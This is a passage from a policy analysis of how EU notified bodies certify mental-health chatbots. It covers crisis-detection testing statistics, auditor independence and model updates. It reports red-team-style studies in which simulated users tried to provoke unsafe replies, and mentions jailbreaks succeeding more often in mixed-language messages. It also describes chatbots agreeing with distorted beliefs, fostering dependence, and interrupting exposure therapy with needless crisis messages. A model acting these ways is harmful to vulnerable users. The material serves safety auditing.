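With the controls in place, the app misses a disclosure in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. This affects up to ten people a month, though a developer might call it very rare.

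The entry also lacks the probability that a missed disclosure ends in death. To estimate the probability of death, the developer would have to multiply this figure by the frequency of missed disclosures, but nobody knows it for chatbots. Even clinicians can't predict individual suicide attempts precisely, as Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) note in *K-Bench*, a test of language models in high-risk conversations. The developer may therefore have to rank the hazard by severity alone.

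### Why language models strain this method

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) argues that risk management should not start from the intended use, as it usually does. In the usual process, which the paper calls "forward-walking", the manufacturer defines a use, derives the hazards from it, and then controls and monitors them. This works for a device built to do one task, but a base model already has a wide range of abilities before anyone gives it a medical purpose, so a developer cannot derive all its possible failures from that purpose.

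Their example is a language model that helps general practitioners look for lung cancer in X-rays. If a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess instead, the model may answer, although nobody has tested it for that use. Similarly, a user of a therapy chatbot could ask whether to stop taking antidepressants, or describe hearing voices. The base model can reply fluently to both, though the developer may never have considered either.

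Estimating the risk of invented information is also difficult. Hardly any language model would be acceptable if the developer treated every invention as potentially fatal, but a developer that treats them all as minor may overlook the rare one that kills someone. Further training can correct the examples that reviewers find, but Onitiu and colleagues argue that it cannot guarantee good behaviour in every plausible situation and may introduce new errors.

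They also worry that a model may learn new uses after it goes on sale. This concern is less convincing, because a deployed model normally keeps the same parameters until someone updates it. However, its replies adapt to what the user wrote earlier in the conversation, and this can still lead it into situations the developer did not anticipate.

One proposed solution is to add a backward step, in which the developer would first explore what the model can do, then decide which questions it may answer and record the risks that remain. This requires information about the base model that its supplier may not provide.

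### Whether controls can limit the risk

A developer can reply that risk management does not require a list of everything a device might do. The maker of an infusion pump identifies the dangerous result, such as an overdose, and adds a limit that works however the error arose, without listing every sequence of buttons a nurse could press. A chatbot's developer can likewise restrict the topics it discusses, filter dangerous messages and refer users to people. Onitiu and colleagues recommend several of these measures, including a separate layer that checks the model's output.

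Sword Health's tests partly support this reply. Its safety layer was about equally effective with two very different base models, so a control can work without a full list of each model's faults. But even with the layer, about one in eight responses to simulated crises was inadequate. A desperate user can also tell the chatbot things that fall outside its narrow purpose.

If the app refers users to staff, the staff may have to read many false alarms. Suppose the fictional app's filter detects 95% of disclosures and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations. Each month it would correctly flag 950 conversations, miss 50 and raise 4,950 false alarms. Staff would have to read almost 200 conversations a day, and only about one in six would contain a real disclosure. They might also be unable to help, because a chatbot usually can't verify who or where the user is. An app that only displays a crisis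 number avoids this work, but its developer can't confirm that anyone called.

These controls make it reasonable to certify a chatbot without listing all its possible failures, provided that someone tests how well the controls work.

### What simulated users have revealed

Researchers can test dangerous conversations without endangering patients by having a second language model play the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models this way. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky, to create 30 simulated users. Each simulated user spoke to each model three times, giving 810 conversations.

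Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users. It was instructed to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe reply without directly asking for self-harm instructions. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the whole conversation, and Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange. Both rated 13 aspects of mental health safety from 1 to 10, including poor responses to self-harm, agreement with distorted beliefs and encouragement of dependence.

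To validate the model's scores, 27 doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the model's scores at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The model's scores were therefore about as reliable as one doctor's opinion, but doctors often disagreed. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team also rated a third of the conversations in full, and agreed with the model's scores more closely than the 27 doctors did.

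Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from the same company as the models acting as the simulated user and the judge, the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below every other model's score in the main test.

Concerning behaviour was most common with users who had psychosis or mania, and occurred at an intermediate rate with users who had depression. It also increased as conversations went on, so testing single messages would have missed much of it. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next replies were safer too, and the effect was still detectable five exchanges later. A filter that intervenes early might therefore also prevent later bad replies.

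These scores do not show how often ordinary users receive dangerous replies, because the simulated users were trying to provoke such replies. The nine tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions have superseded all of them.

Vowels and colleagues tested more recent models in K-Bench, published in September 2026. They compared 125 configurations of 33 base models by testing each in conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated patients. In 160 of the cases, the patient was at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-4o scored the replies, and its scores matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items in a sample of 151 conversations.

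The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement. They were much less consistent at asking about the danger, for example how immediate it was and what might protect the person, with scores averaging 79.9 and ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. A chatbot can therefore give someone a crisis number without finding out how much danger they are in. That might satisfy the fictional developer's claim as written, but a clinician would expect more.

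GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score for handling risk. Their developers have since released successors to both. One of the study's two lead authors works for the company Kivira Health, and another author has since joined OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5.

A developer can't simply cite its base model's score, because a therapy app's system prompt could raise or lower it. K-Bench also compared each model's handling of risk with and without instructions to act therapeutically. In 61 comparisons, the instructions raised the score 24 times and lowered it 37 times. One small model gained almost 18 points, while another lost six.

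### When a safety measure does harm

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether their safety measures create new hazards. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) describe a possible example in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. They tested four models on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy, in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder recount a traumatic memory in detail until it becomes less distressing. The therapist should normally help the patient stay with the memory.

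Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS-20B often interrupted the patient with breathing exercises and assurances that they were safe. Gemini sometimes treated the memory as an ongoing emergency. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model mentioned a crisis line or emergency services during an exercise where this was inappropriate, only two of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have replaced at least the Claude and Gemini versions.

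The paper attributes these interruptions to safety training. That is plausible, but the researchers compared four finished models rather than one model with and without the training. Their most dramatic result, a collapse in therapeutic quality when patients were in imminent danger, comes from only six scenarios. The paper also gives two different scores for Sonnet 4.6 in those scenarios, 0.72 and 0.33. Three language models, not clinicians, scored the replies, and their average ratings of therapeutic quality ranged from 0.52 to 0.90.

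A second experiment used exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In 29 of them, the researchers added distressing statements, such as that the patient had been having thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet 4.6 usually completed the exercise, but in 31% of cases at least one judge noted that it had added a safety message. Suhas and colleagues counted these messages as interference and described Qwen and Gemini, which added almost none, as robust.

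The opposite judgement seems more reasonable for an app that depressed people use alone. Someone who mentions thoughts of self-harm needs a reply that addresses them, and a model would earn credit on K-Bench for asking about them. The same reply can fail one test and pass another. A notified body needs to decide which behaviour is right for the app's intended purpose before it uses either kind of score.

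### Evidence from therapy apps

There is less evidence on apps built for mental health than on general-purpose models. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, updated in 2026, reports that none of 29 commercial chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response to suicide risk. It also reports that chatbots agreed with experts about very low and very high risk but could not reliably distinguish the levels in between. The K-Bench results suggest that apps built on the best current models could do better.

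An AI model designed for therapy won't necessarily respond more safely in a crisis than a general one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both general and specialist models respond inconsistently to simulated messages about suicide.

Developers also publish little about their own tests. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about Woebot, a well-known therapy chatbot whose consumer app closed in 2025. The company said it had trained Woebot to detect concerning language and continually tested its accuracy, but it gave no figures. Users had to trust the company, whereas a notified body could have demanded the figures.

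The study of Ash, mostly by the developer's researchers, is more informative because it used real conversations. Reviewers found only three conversations in which both the safety filter and the conversational model failed, but they may have missed some failures.

### How many clean conversations are enough

A test without failures proves more when it includes more conversations. If an app fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. When *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

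| Independent tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row (calculated with the exact formula) matches the size of a real test. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a researcher posed as a troubled teenager and asked ten chatbots to endorse six harmful ideas each. Even if a chatbot had rejected all six, it might still have endorsed more than a third of similar ideas.

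If the app fails once during testing, the developer would need more conversations, about 47,000, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The app must also be much safer than that limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure, compared with 74% at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

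The number of tests needed also depends on whether each test is a disclosure or an ordinary conversation. In the fictional developer's hazard entry, the app missed a disclosure in 1 of every 10,000 conversations of all kinds. Only 1% of conversations contained a disclosure, so the app missed 1% of disclosures, and 300 tests with suicidal users and no misses could support that rate. To show that the app misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 disclosures, the developer would need 30,000 simulated disclosures or about three million ordinary conversations, again with no misses.

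#### Why repeats count for less

The formula assumes that each test is independent, but repeated conversations with the same simulated user tend to go the same way. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (October 2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked five models each of 30 questions 100 times through an API and 100 times through a consumer app. In about three quarters of the 300 combinations of question, model and route, either all 100 replies answered the question directly or none did, so the replies after the first few added almost no information.

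Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when repeats are no more alike than other tests and 1 when they are identical. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a value of 0.75 for their three repeats. The effective number of tests is roughly the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation. Their 90 conversations with each model gave about as much information as 36 independent ones. The figure of 36 is only an illustration, because they calculated the correlation from scores across all the models, not from the failures of a single model.

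By the same calculation, 30,000 conversations with only 30 profiles would be equivalent to about 40 independent tests, and the upper bound would be around 7% rather than 1 in 10,000. A few repeats of each profile are still useful because a chatbot's replies vary from run to run, but most of the effort should go into creating different profiles.

### What a safety audit has to cover

An auditor should test the app that patients will use, with its system prompt, memory and safety filters. Cantor and colleagues found that models directly answered the most dangerous questions about suicide 24.8% of the time through the developers' interface, but 4.6% of the time through the companies' own consumer products. Gemini was the exception and answered slightly more questions directly in its consumer product. A therapy app has its own safeguards, so neither figure would predict its behaviour. Refusing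 to answer can also be unsafe, because a user in danger may need a helpful reply.

The conversations also need to be long. Even with 20 turns, K-Bench's conversations with simulated patients sometimes ended before the chatbot could discuss a safety plan. People may use a therapy app for weeks, so the auditor should include several sessions with the same simulated user. Some users should disclose suicidal thoughts late or indirectly, as the Ash user with a private code did.

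K-Bench and the study by Cantor and colleagues used only English. An app sold across the EU may receive messages in many languages, and some users will mix two in one sentence. Suhas and colleagues cite a study in which attempts to get round models' safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time in mixed-language messages. That study measured deliberate attacks rather than failures to recognise a user in crisis, but the difference is a good reason to test the app in every language the developer offers.

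The simulated users should include people outside the app's target group who are likely to use it anyway. An audit limited to mild depression would leave out psychosis and mania, which produced the most concerning replies in the tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues. The audit should also include adolescents if they can easily download the app.

Clinicians can't realistically score every reply. In the same tests, doctors took about 22 minutes to rate 16 exchanges and were paid $65 for each such session. At that rate, rating every exchange once in 30,000 conversations of 20 exchanges each would take almost 14,000 hours and cost about $2.4 million. A language model therefore has to do most of the scoring, but even a small error rate matters when failures are rare. If the app fails in 1 of 10,000 conversations, 30,000 conversations will contain about three failures. A model that wrongly flags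 1% of good conversations will add about 300 false alarms.

Clinicians should therefore read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many failures the judge misses. They also need to agree on the scoring rules beforehand. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time.

Finally, the auditor should use test cases that the developer has not seen. Clinicians and suicide prevention experts helped design VERA-MH, a public test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk (*VERA-MH*, 2026). *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a study that compared the test's automated ratings with clinicians' ratings and supported the test's reliability. Because the test is public, other researchers can find its mistakes, but developers can also train their chatbots to pass it. K-Bench uses secret cases to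 prevent this, which makes outside criticism harder. An auditor could publish the method and some examples but write new cases for each audit.

A notified body could commission such tests or run them itself. If it asks the developer to run them, someone else should supply the cases and check the scores. The results would apply only to the version tested and would support a narrower claim than "recognises a suicidal crisis". For example, if the app had no failures in 3,000 varied disclosures, the developer could say that this version probably fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated crises of the kinds and in the languages tested.

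## How independent the notified body is of the developer

The developer of a therapy app chooses the notified body and pays its fees, and certification becomes slower and more expensive for the developer if the notified body demands difficult tests. The MDR therefore regulates their relationship in detail.

### The safeguards in Annex VII

Under Annex VII of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a notified body and its assessors may not design, make, supply, install or own the devices they assess. They must also be independent of the developer's competitors, although they may certify those competitors' products. They may not sell advice to the developer on designing, marketing or maintaining its device, or have links to a company that does.

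Assessors can still answer questions under the ban on consultancy. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025), they can discuss "what needs to be fulfilled" but not how to fulfil it. An assessor could tell the fictional chatbot's developer that its file contains no tests with users who only hint at suicide, but could not suggest a system prompt that would handle such users better. The guidance also rules out trial reviews of clinical data before the developer has applied.

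Other rules apply to the assessors personally. Their pay cannot depend on the results of assessments, and according to the guidance, even a bonus for general targets can be a problem if it indirectly rewards favourable results. Anyone who has worked for a developer or advised it cannot assess it for three years afterwards. Top managers must publish declarations of interest. Under the guidance, these declarations are not enough, and the notified body should also look into shareholdings, relatives and past jobs.

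Notified bodies must also rotate their assessors. Annex IX in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* generally bars a lead auditor from attending audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Rotation keeps auditors from growing too close to a client, but each new auditor has to learn how the chatbot works.

### Who supervises the notified bodies

Each member state has an authority that assesses organisations applying to become notified bodies. According to Advisera's copy of Article 39, a joint team also takes part, normally with three experts, one representing the European Commission and the rest from other member states. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) then makes a recommendation. If the member state designates the applicant, the Commission and the other member states have 28 days to object.

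After that, the European Union requires the authority to audit the notified body on site at least once a year and to watch its auditors work at a manufacturer's premises. The authority also reviews a sample of the files the notified body has assessed, to check whether the evidence supports its conclusions. A joint team helps re-assess the whole organisation after three years and then every fourth year. If the authority finds serious failings, it can suspend or withdraw the designation and order the notified body to withdraw certificates it should not have issued.

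Rereading files is probably the most useful of these checks for a therapy app, because an official whom the developer does not pay would look at the evidence for the app's claims. But the authority must give particular attention to high-risk devices, so it might never pick a class IIa chatbot. It may also lack the knowledge to judge one. When the European Union tightened supervision in 2013, it acknowledged that these authorities did not always know enough about the products to tell whether a notified body had done its job properly.

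Member states report every year on their supervision of notified bodies, but the public sees only a summary. Someone who uses a certified app may therefore be unable to find out that an authority has criticised the notified body that assessed it.

### The incentive that remains

Annex VII keeps assessors' pay independent of the results of their assessments, but it cannot do the same for the notified body's income. The developer of a certified app pays the notified body for yearly audits, reviews of changes and renewals for as long as it remains a client. A notified body that insists on an expensive trial may lose those fees to one that accepts weaker evidence.

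The MDR makes it harder for developers to shop around for a notified body. It limits them to one application at a time and requires notified bodies to record refusals and withdrawn applications in a database that other notified bodies can read. The European Union also prohibits notified bodies from advertising their assessments as quicker, easier or less strict than others. Developers and their consultants can still compare experiences in private.

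A developer can also change notified bodies after certification. The coordination group's guidance lets the new body skip the full assessment if it has enough information about its predecessor's work, though it must still audit the company and review a sample of files. This is sensible when a notified body closes, but it also makes it easier for a developer to leave a demanding one.

A notified body with more applications than it can handle may have little incentive to please clients, because it can easily replace one that leaves. A notified body that certifies a dangerous product also risks harming its reputation, losing its designation and facing claims for damages. The pressure to please clients is probably greatest on a small or new notified body that depends on a few of them.

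### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants for almost two decades. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines agency discovered that it had been filling them with a cheap, unauthorised gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews.

TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP, maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that France's highest court recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud in the criminal case against the company's executives.

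Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it could have detected the fraud by looking at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. The answer, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), had three parts:

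- Under the directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
- If there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- The notified body's involvement was meant to protect the people who used the devices, but national law decided whether they could claim damages from it.

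French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable in the PIP breast implant case. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned the appeal ruling in 2018, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). In 2021, judges in Aix-en-Provence ruled in favour of more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), they said TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. A Paris court also found TÜV Rheinland liable that year but rejected claims from women who had received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland.

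In May 2023, the Court of Cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance (Le Quotidien du Médecin). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two further rulings, from 2024, which held that a certifier could be liable if it should have made inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the circumstances, that could have revealed the defect.

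These rulings are consistent with *Schmitt* if the mismatch between gel and implants counts as evidence that should have made TÜV Rheinland investigate. A therapy app's developer could leave similar evidence. Suppose its technical documentation names an expensive base model, but the company switches most conversations to a cheaper one after the audit. The chat window would look the same, but the supplier's invoices would show which model the company had paid for. In an hour or two, an auditor could compare those invoices with the number of conversations.

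### The fake hip implant

PIP hid what it was doing, but in 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested whether notified bodies would accept a product whose faults were visible in its file. They invented a metal hip implant based on one that had been recalled worldwide for safety reasons, then approached 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes how the reporters' search for a certificate took them to an office in Seoul, where they posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer.

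Organisations in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the implant, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one notified body told the reporters that it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. The notified body's fee also depended on whether the product passed.

The approval was provisional, not a certificate, and a full assessment might have exposed the implant. The investigation also does not show how common lenient notified bodies were. But a manufacturer needed only one, because a certificate from any notified body gave access to the whole EU market.

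### What the MDR changed

The European Commission (2013) responded before the MDR existed by recommending that notified bodies visit manufacturers in addition to their regular audits. The MDR then turned several such measures into law:

| Failure | Rule in the MDR | Limit for a therapy app |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland did not detect PIP's cheap gel | Notified bodies must make unannounced audits and test samples | They need to do so only once every five years |
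| The amount of gel did not match the number of implants | Notified bodies must compare purchased materials with finished products where appropriate | The rule covers only class III |
| Some notified bodies appeared to favour manufacturers | Joint teams assess them, and authorities reread some of their files | The detailed findings are confidential |
| A fee depended on the result | Staff pay cannot depend on results, and notified bodies publish their standard fees | The developer still chooses and pays |

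There is little public evidence on whether these rules work. A good test would compare how often notified bodies approved unsafe products before and after the MDR, but no such comparison appears to exist. No one is known to have repeated the undercover investigation under the new rules. The refusal figures and the coming yearly reports on time and cost cannot show whether notified bodies' decisions were right.

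### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in India. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The experiment lasted two years and had four elements:

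1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual price.
3. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because their owners could no longer rely on a favourable report.

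Duflo and colleagues tested these changes mainly as a package, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Random assignment might have done little if nobody had repeated the measurements.

#### Whether the result applies to software

The Gujarat auditors often reported false numbers. There is no evidence that notified bodies do this. The greater risk with a therapy app is that an assessor accepts an easy test or a weak trial, and experts could disagree about whether that was a mistake. Notified bodies are also supervised more closely than those auditors were. The 80% reduction is therefore not a forecast for European certification.

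Repeating the measurements would be harder too. The law limits a factory's emissions in fixed units, but there is no agreed limit for how often a chatbot may miss a suicidal crisis. Once a developer states a failure rate, though, someone else can check it.

Suppose the fictional app's developer reports two failures in 1,000 simulated disclosures of suicidal thoughts, a rate of 0.2%. A separate team then runs 200 new disclosures of the same kind. If the true rate is 0.2%, the team has a 33% chance of seeing at least one failure, so one failure would be weak evidence against the developer's figure. Six failures would be very strong evidence against it, because the chance of seeing at least six would be below 1 in 100,000. These calculations assume that the conversations are independent and that both teams score them the same way.

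Such a check would not be expensive. Having clinicians rate every exchange in 200 conversations of 20 exchanges each would cost about $16,000 at the rate paid to the doctors in Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests. If developers knew they might be randomly selected for this check, they would have a good reason to report their results honestly.

### Four kinds of independence

The independence rules in Annex VII are mainly about money and corporate ties. A notified body could follow all of them and still rely on the developer for nearly everything it knows about the app.

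A notified body is financially independent if it loses nothing by refusing a certificate. The present system achieves this for individual assessors, at least on paper, but not for the notified body that employs them.

A notified body is organisationally independent if it has no part in designing or selling the app and shares no owner with the developer. The MDR is strongest on this kind of independence. For Prof. Valmed, for example, VDE's testing centre was checking its own software, but the notified body, MDC, was a separate organisation.

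#### Who ran the tests

Evidence is independent if someone other than the developer wrote the test cases, ran them and scored the results. Annex IX does not require this.

The MDR is stricter in type-examination, where the notified body examines a specimen of the product. The notified body must write a test plan and take full responsibility for the results. It can consider test reports submitted by the manufacturer only if a competent, independent assessment body issued them. The developer of a class IIb app could choose this procedure but has little reason to, because Annex IX lets it supply its own tests.

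For chatbots, how independent the evidence is also depends on which language models simulate the patient and score the replies. A model may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat worse when GPT-5 replaced the Claude models in both roles. An independent tester should therefore use models from more than one company.

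#### Who understands the product

An assessor who doesn't understand psychotherapy or language models has to trust the developer's explanations, even with no financial reason to. Under the coordination group's guidance, a notified body should have at least one qualified assessor for each type of device when it is first designated, and two when it is re-assessed. Language models are not a separate type, so an assessor could qualify for software through years of work on programs that analyse scans.

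Notified bodies must also have a clinician who decides when a file needs a specialist. A clinician who doesn't work in mental health might not realise that a trial's comparison group was too weak, or that a chatbot's calm reply to a traumatised patient was bad therapy. Bringing in a psychotherapist would solve only part of the problem, because they might not know how a new system prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour.

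Independence and expertise can conflict. Product reviewers need two years of relevant professional experience, and under the guidance, notified bodies are usually expected to hire people from industry. Many of the people who know therapy chatbots best will have worked for the companies that make them. The three-year ban prevents them from assessing a former employer, but they may still bring its assumptions about what counts as a good test. Universities and hospitals could supply other experts, but the notified body would also need to check their ties to developers.

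#### The company behind the base model

A therapy app's safety also depends on the company that trained its base model. Annex VII requires the notified body to sign its certification contract only with the manufacturer, so the notified body may have no contract with that company.

A notified body can audit a supplier's premises if the supplier strongly influences whether the product meets the rules, particularly if the manufacturer lacks control over the supplier. Both conditions could easily apply to a small developer that rents a model from a large AI company. Under the coordination group's guidance, a certificate for the supplier's quality system does not by itself remove the need for such an audit. But the notified body can enter only if the developer's contract with the supplier gives it that right, and a small customer may be unable to negotiate this.

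The notified body must also be independent of the supplier. Annex VII prohibits it from advising suppliers on the devices it assesses, and under the guidance, it should look for conflicts of interest involving them. A conflict could arise if a testing group earned far more from other work for an AI company than from certifying an app built on that company's model.

If the supplier refuses access, the notified body can still have the finished app tested from the outside. The tests would show how the current version behaves, but not how the supplier trained it or what the next version will change.

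### The notified bodies' case

Notified bodies argue that independent checks find faults before patients are harmed. In July 2026, they published an open letter against the Commission's proposed reform of the MDR. According to the TÜV-Verband, authorities would often discover faults under the reform only after they suspected a problem or someone had been hurt. The association also warned that the changes would endanger the notified bodies' economic basis.

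That is an obvious conflict of interest. Notified bodies earn more when the law requires more checks, so they have a reason to defend frequent audits, but they don't necessarily earn more when those audits are strict.

Defenders' strongest argument for the present model is practical. Private organisations can specialise and hire staff as demand grows, while a single public agency could become a bottleneck for every medical device in Europe. A developer with an unusual product can also look for a notified body that understands it. A public inspector might have missed the deliberate fraud in the PIP case too, although inspectors from a public agency did eventually find it.

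Team-NB (2026), the association of notified bodies, wants surveillance to depend on a device's risk and the manufacturer's record. This would let assessors spend more time on new or unreliable companies. But a notified body would help write its own client's record, and a good record would lead to lighter checks, so the proposal would need someone independent to check those records.

### Changing who chooses and pays

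The Gujarat experiment suggests several reforms, which differ widely in cost:

| Reform | Main benefit | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body assigns the notified body | Developers cannot look for a lenient assessor | Low to moderate | It needs a change to the MDR and enough assessors who understand chatbots |
| Developers pay into a common fund | Notified bodies cannot compete on price or link fees to results | Moderate | Someone must set fair fees for very different products |
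| A separate laboratory runs the tests | The evidence no longer comes from the developer | Moderate to high | It needs clinicians, secret test cases and access to the app |
| Notified bodies publish their reports | Outsiders can find weak assessments | Low | The MDR protects confidential information |

Assigning notified bodies to developers, instead of letting developers choose, would do the most to remove the incentive to be lenient. Suppose five of the 52 notified bodies were lenient. A developer who knew which ones could always choose one of them, but random assignment would produce a lenient body only about 10% of the time. Assignment could not be fully random, because few notified bodies have assessed language models. If only two were competent to assess therapy chatbots, developers would still have a fair idea of who would read their files.

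A common fund would achieve little unless notified bodies were also assigned to developers. If developers still chose their notified body, it would have to please them to get its share of the fund. A fixed fee could also lead to hurried work if it were too low for a difficult product.

A separate laboratory would make the financial pressure on the notified body matter less, though it would not remove it, because an assessor who had received poor results from the laboratory would find it much harder to justify a certificate. One laboratory could serve every notified body, so they would not each have to find their own experts in simulated patients. The laboratory would need strict rules of its own, since developers might otherwise hire its staff or learn its test cases.

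Published reports would be the quickest improvement. They could list the version of the app, the claims the notified body accepted, who ran each test and how many conversations failed, without revealing the system prompt or the test cases. A developer can already agree to publish this. To make it mandatory under the MDR, legislators would need to extend something like the existing public summaries for class III devices to therapy apps.

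A reasonable start would be to combine published reports with repeat tests of a random sample of certified chatbots. Notified bodies already have the right to demand further evidence, so they could organise these tests while legislators debate who should choose and pay the notified bodies.

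## What happens to the certificate when the model changes

The fictional chatbot's third claim is that it is always improving, so its developer will keep changing the product after a notified body has assessed one version of it. The certificate can last five years, but language models change much faster. The two leading models in K-Bench, published in September 2026, had successors by December.

### Which changes need approval

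Annex IX of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation has two rules on changes. Section 4.10 covers products whose technical documentation has its own certificate, mainly class III devices and some class IIb implants. Their manufacturers need approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

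The fictional chatbot would probably be in class IIa or IIb, where the certificate covers the company's quality management system. Under Section 2.4, the developer must then report any plan for "substantial changes" to that system or to the range of devices it covers. The notified body assesses the plan, decides whether it needs another audit and records its approval in a supplement. BSI's *PMCF and PMPF Plans* (2024), a letter from a notified body to its clients, makes the same distinction between the two kinds of certificate.

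Read literally, section 2.4 misses the most important change a therapy app can undergo, a new base model, because that change may neither alter the company's procedures nor add a device to its range. Annex VII of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) partly closes this gap. It requires notified bodies to have contracts and procedures for changes to a device's approved design, its intended use and the claims made for it, and to check how significant each change is. SGS's *Medical device notification of changes, regulatory action, consultancy or services rendered*, for example, tells clients to report beforehand any change that may affect the MDR's safety and performance requirements. Whether a developer has to report a new base model may therefore depend on its private contract with its notified body.

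Approving a change can take months under the European Commission's rules for 2027. The 30-day review and 90-day assessment may be followed by another 20 days for the supplement, and the notified body can stop the clock up to five times during the review and assessment. A developer that updates its app every few weeks therefore has an obvious reason to describe most updates as minor.

Annex IX requires a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if it finds that a product on the market differs from its technical documentation. The rule makes no exception for a difference that a supplier caused.

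### What counts as significant for software

The MDR does not define a substantial change. The most detailed official examples are in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG 2020-3, 2023). The guidance covers older devices that manufacturers may keep selling under the previous directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, provided they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. It applies only by analogy to a chatbot certified under the MDR.

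The consequences also differ. A significant change ends an older device's right to use the transitional rules, whereas an MDR-certified device may need only a supplement. Still, the examples show what regulators consider important:

| Usually not significant | Usually significant |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error to restore the original specification | Changing an algorithm in a way that may alter diagnosis or therapy |
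| Reducing delays | Making a major change to the architecture or a component |
| Updating security | Adding a medical feature that may change the therapy |
| Adding languages or changing the layout of the interface | Replacing required user input with an automatic control loop |

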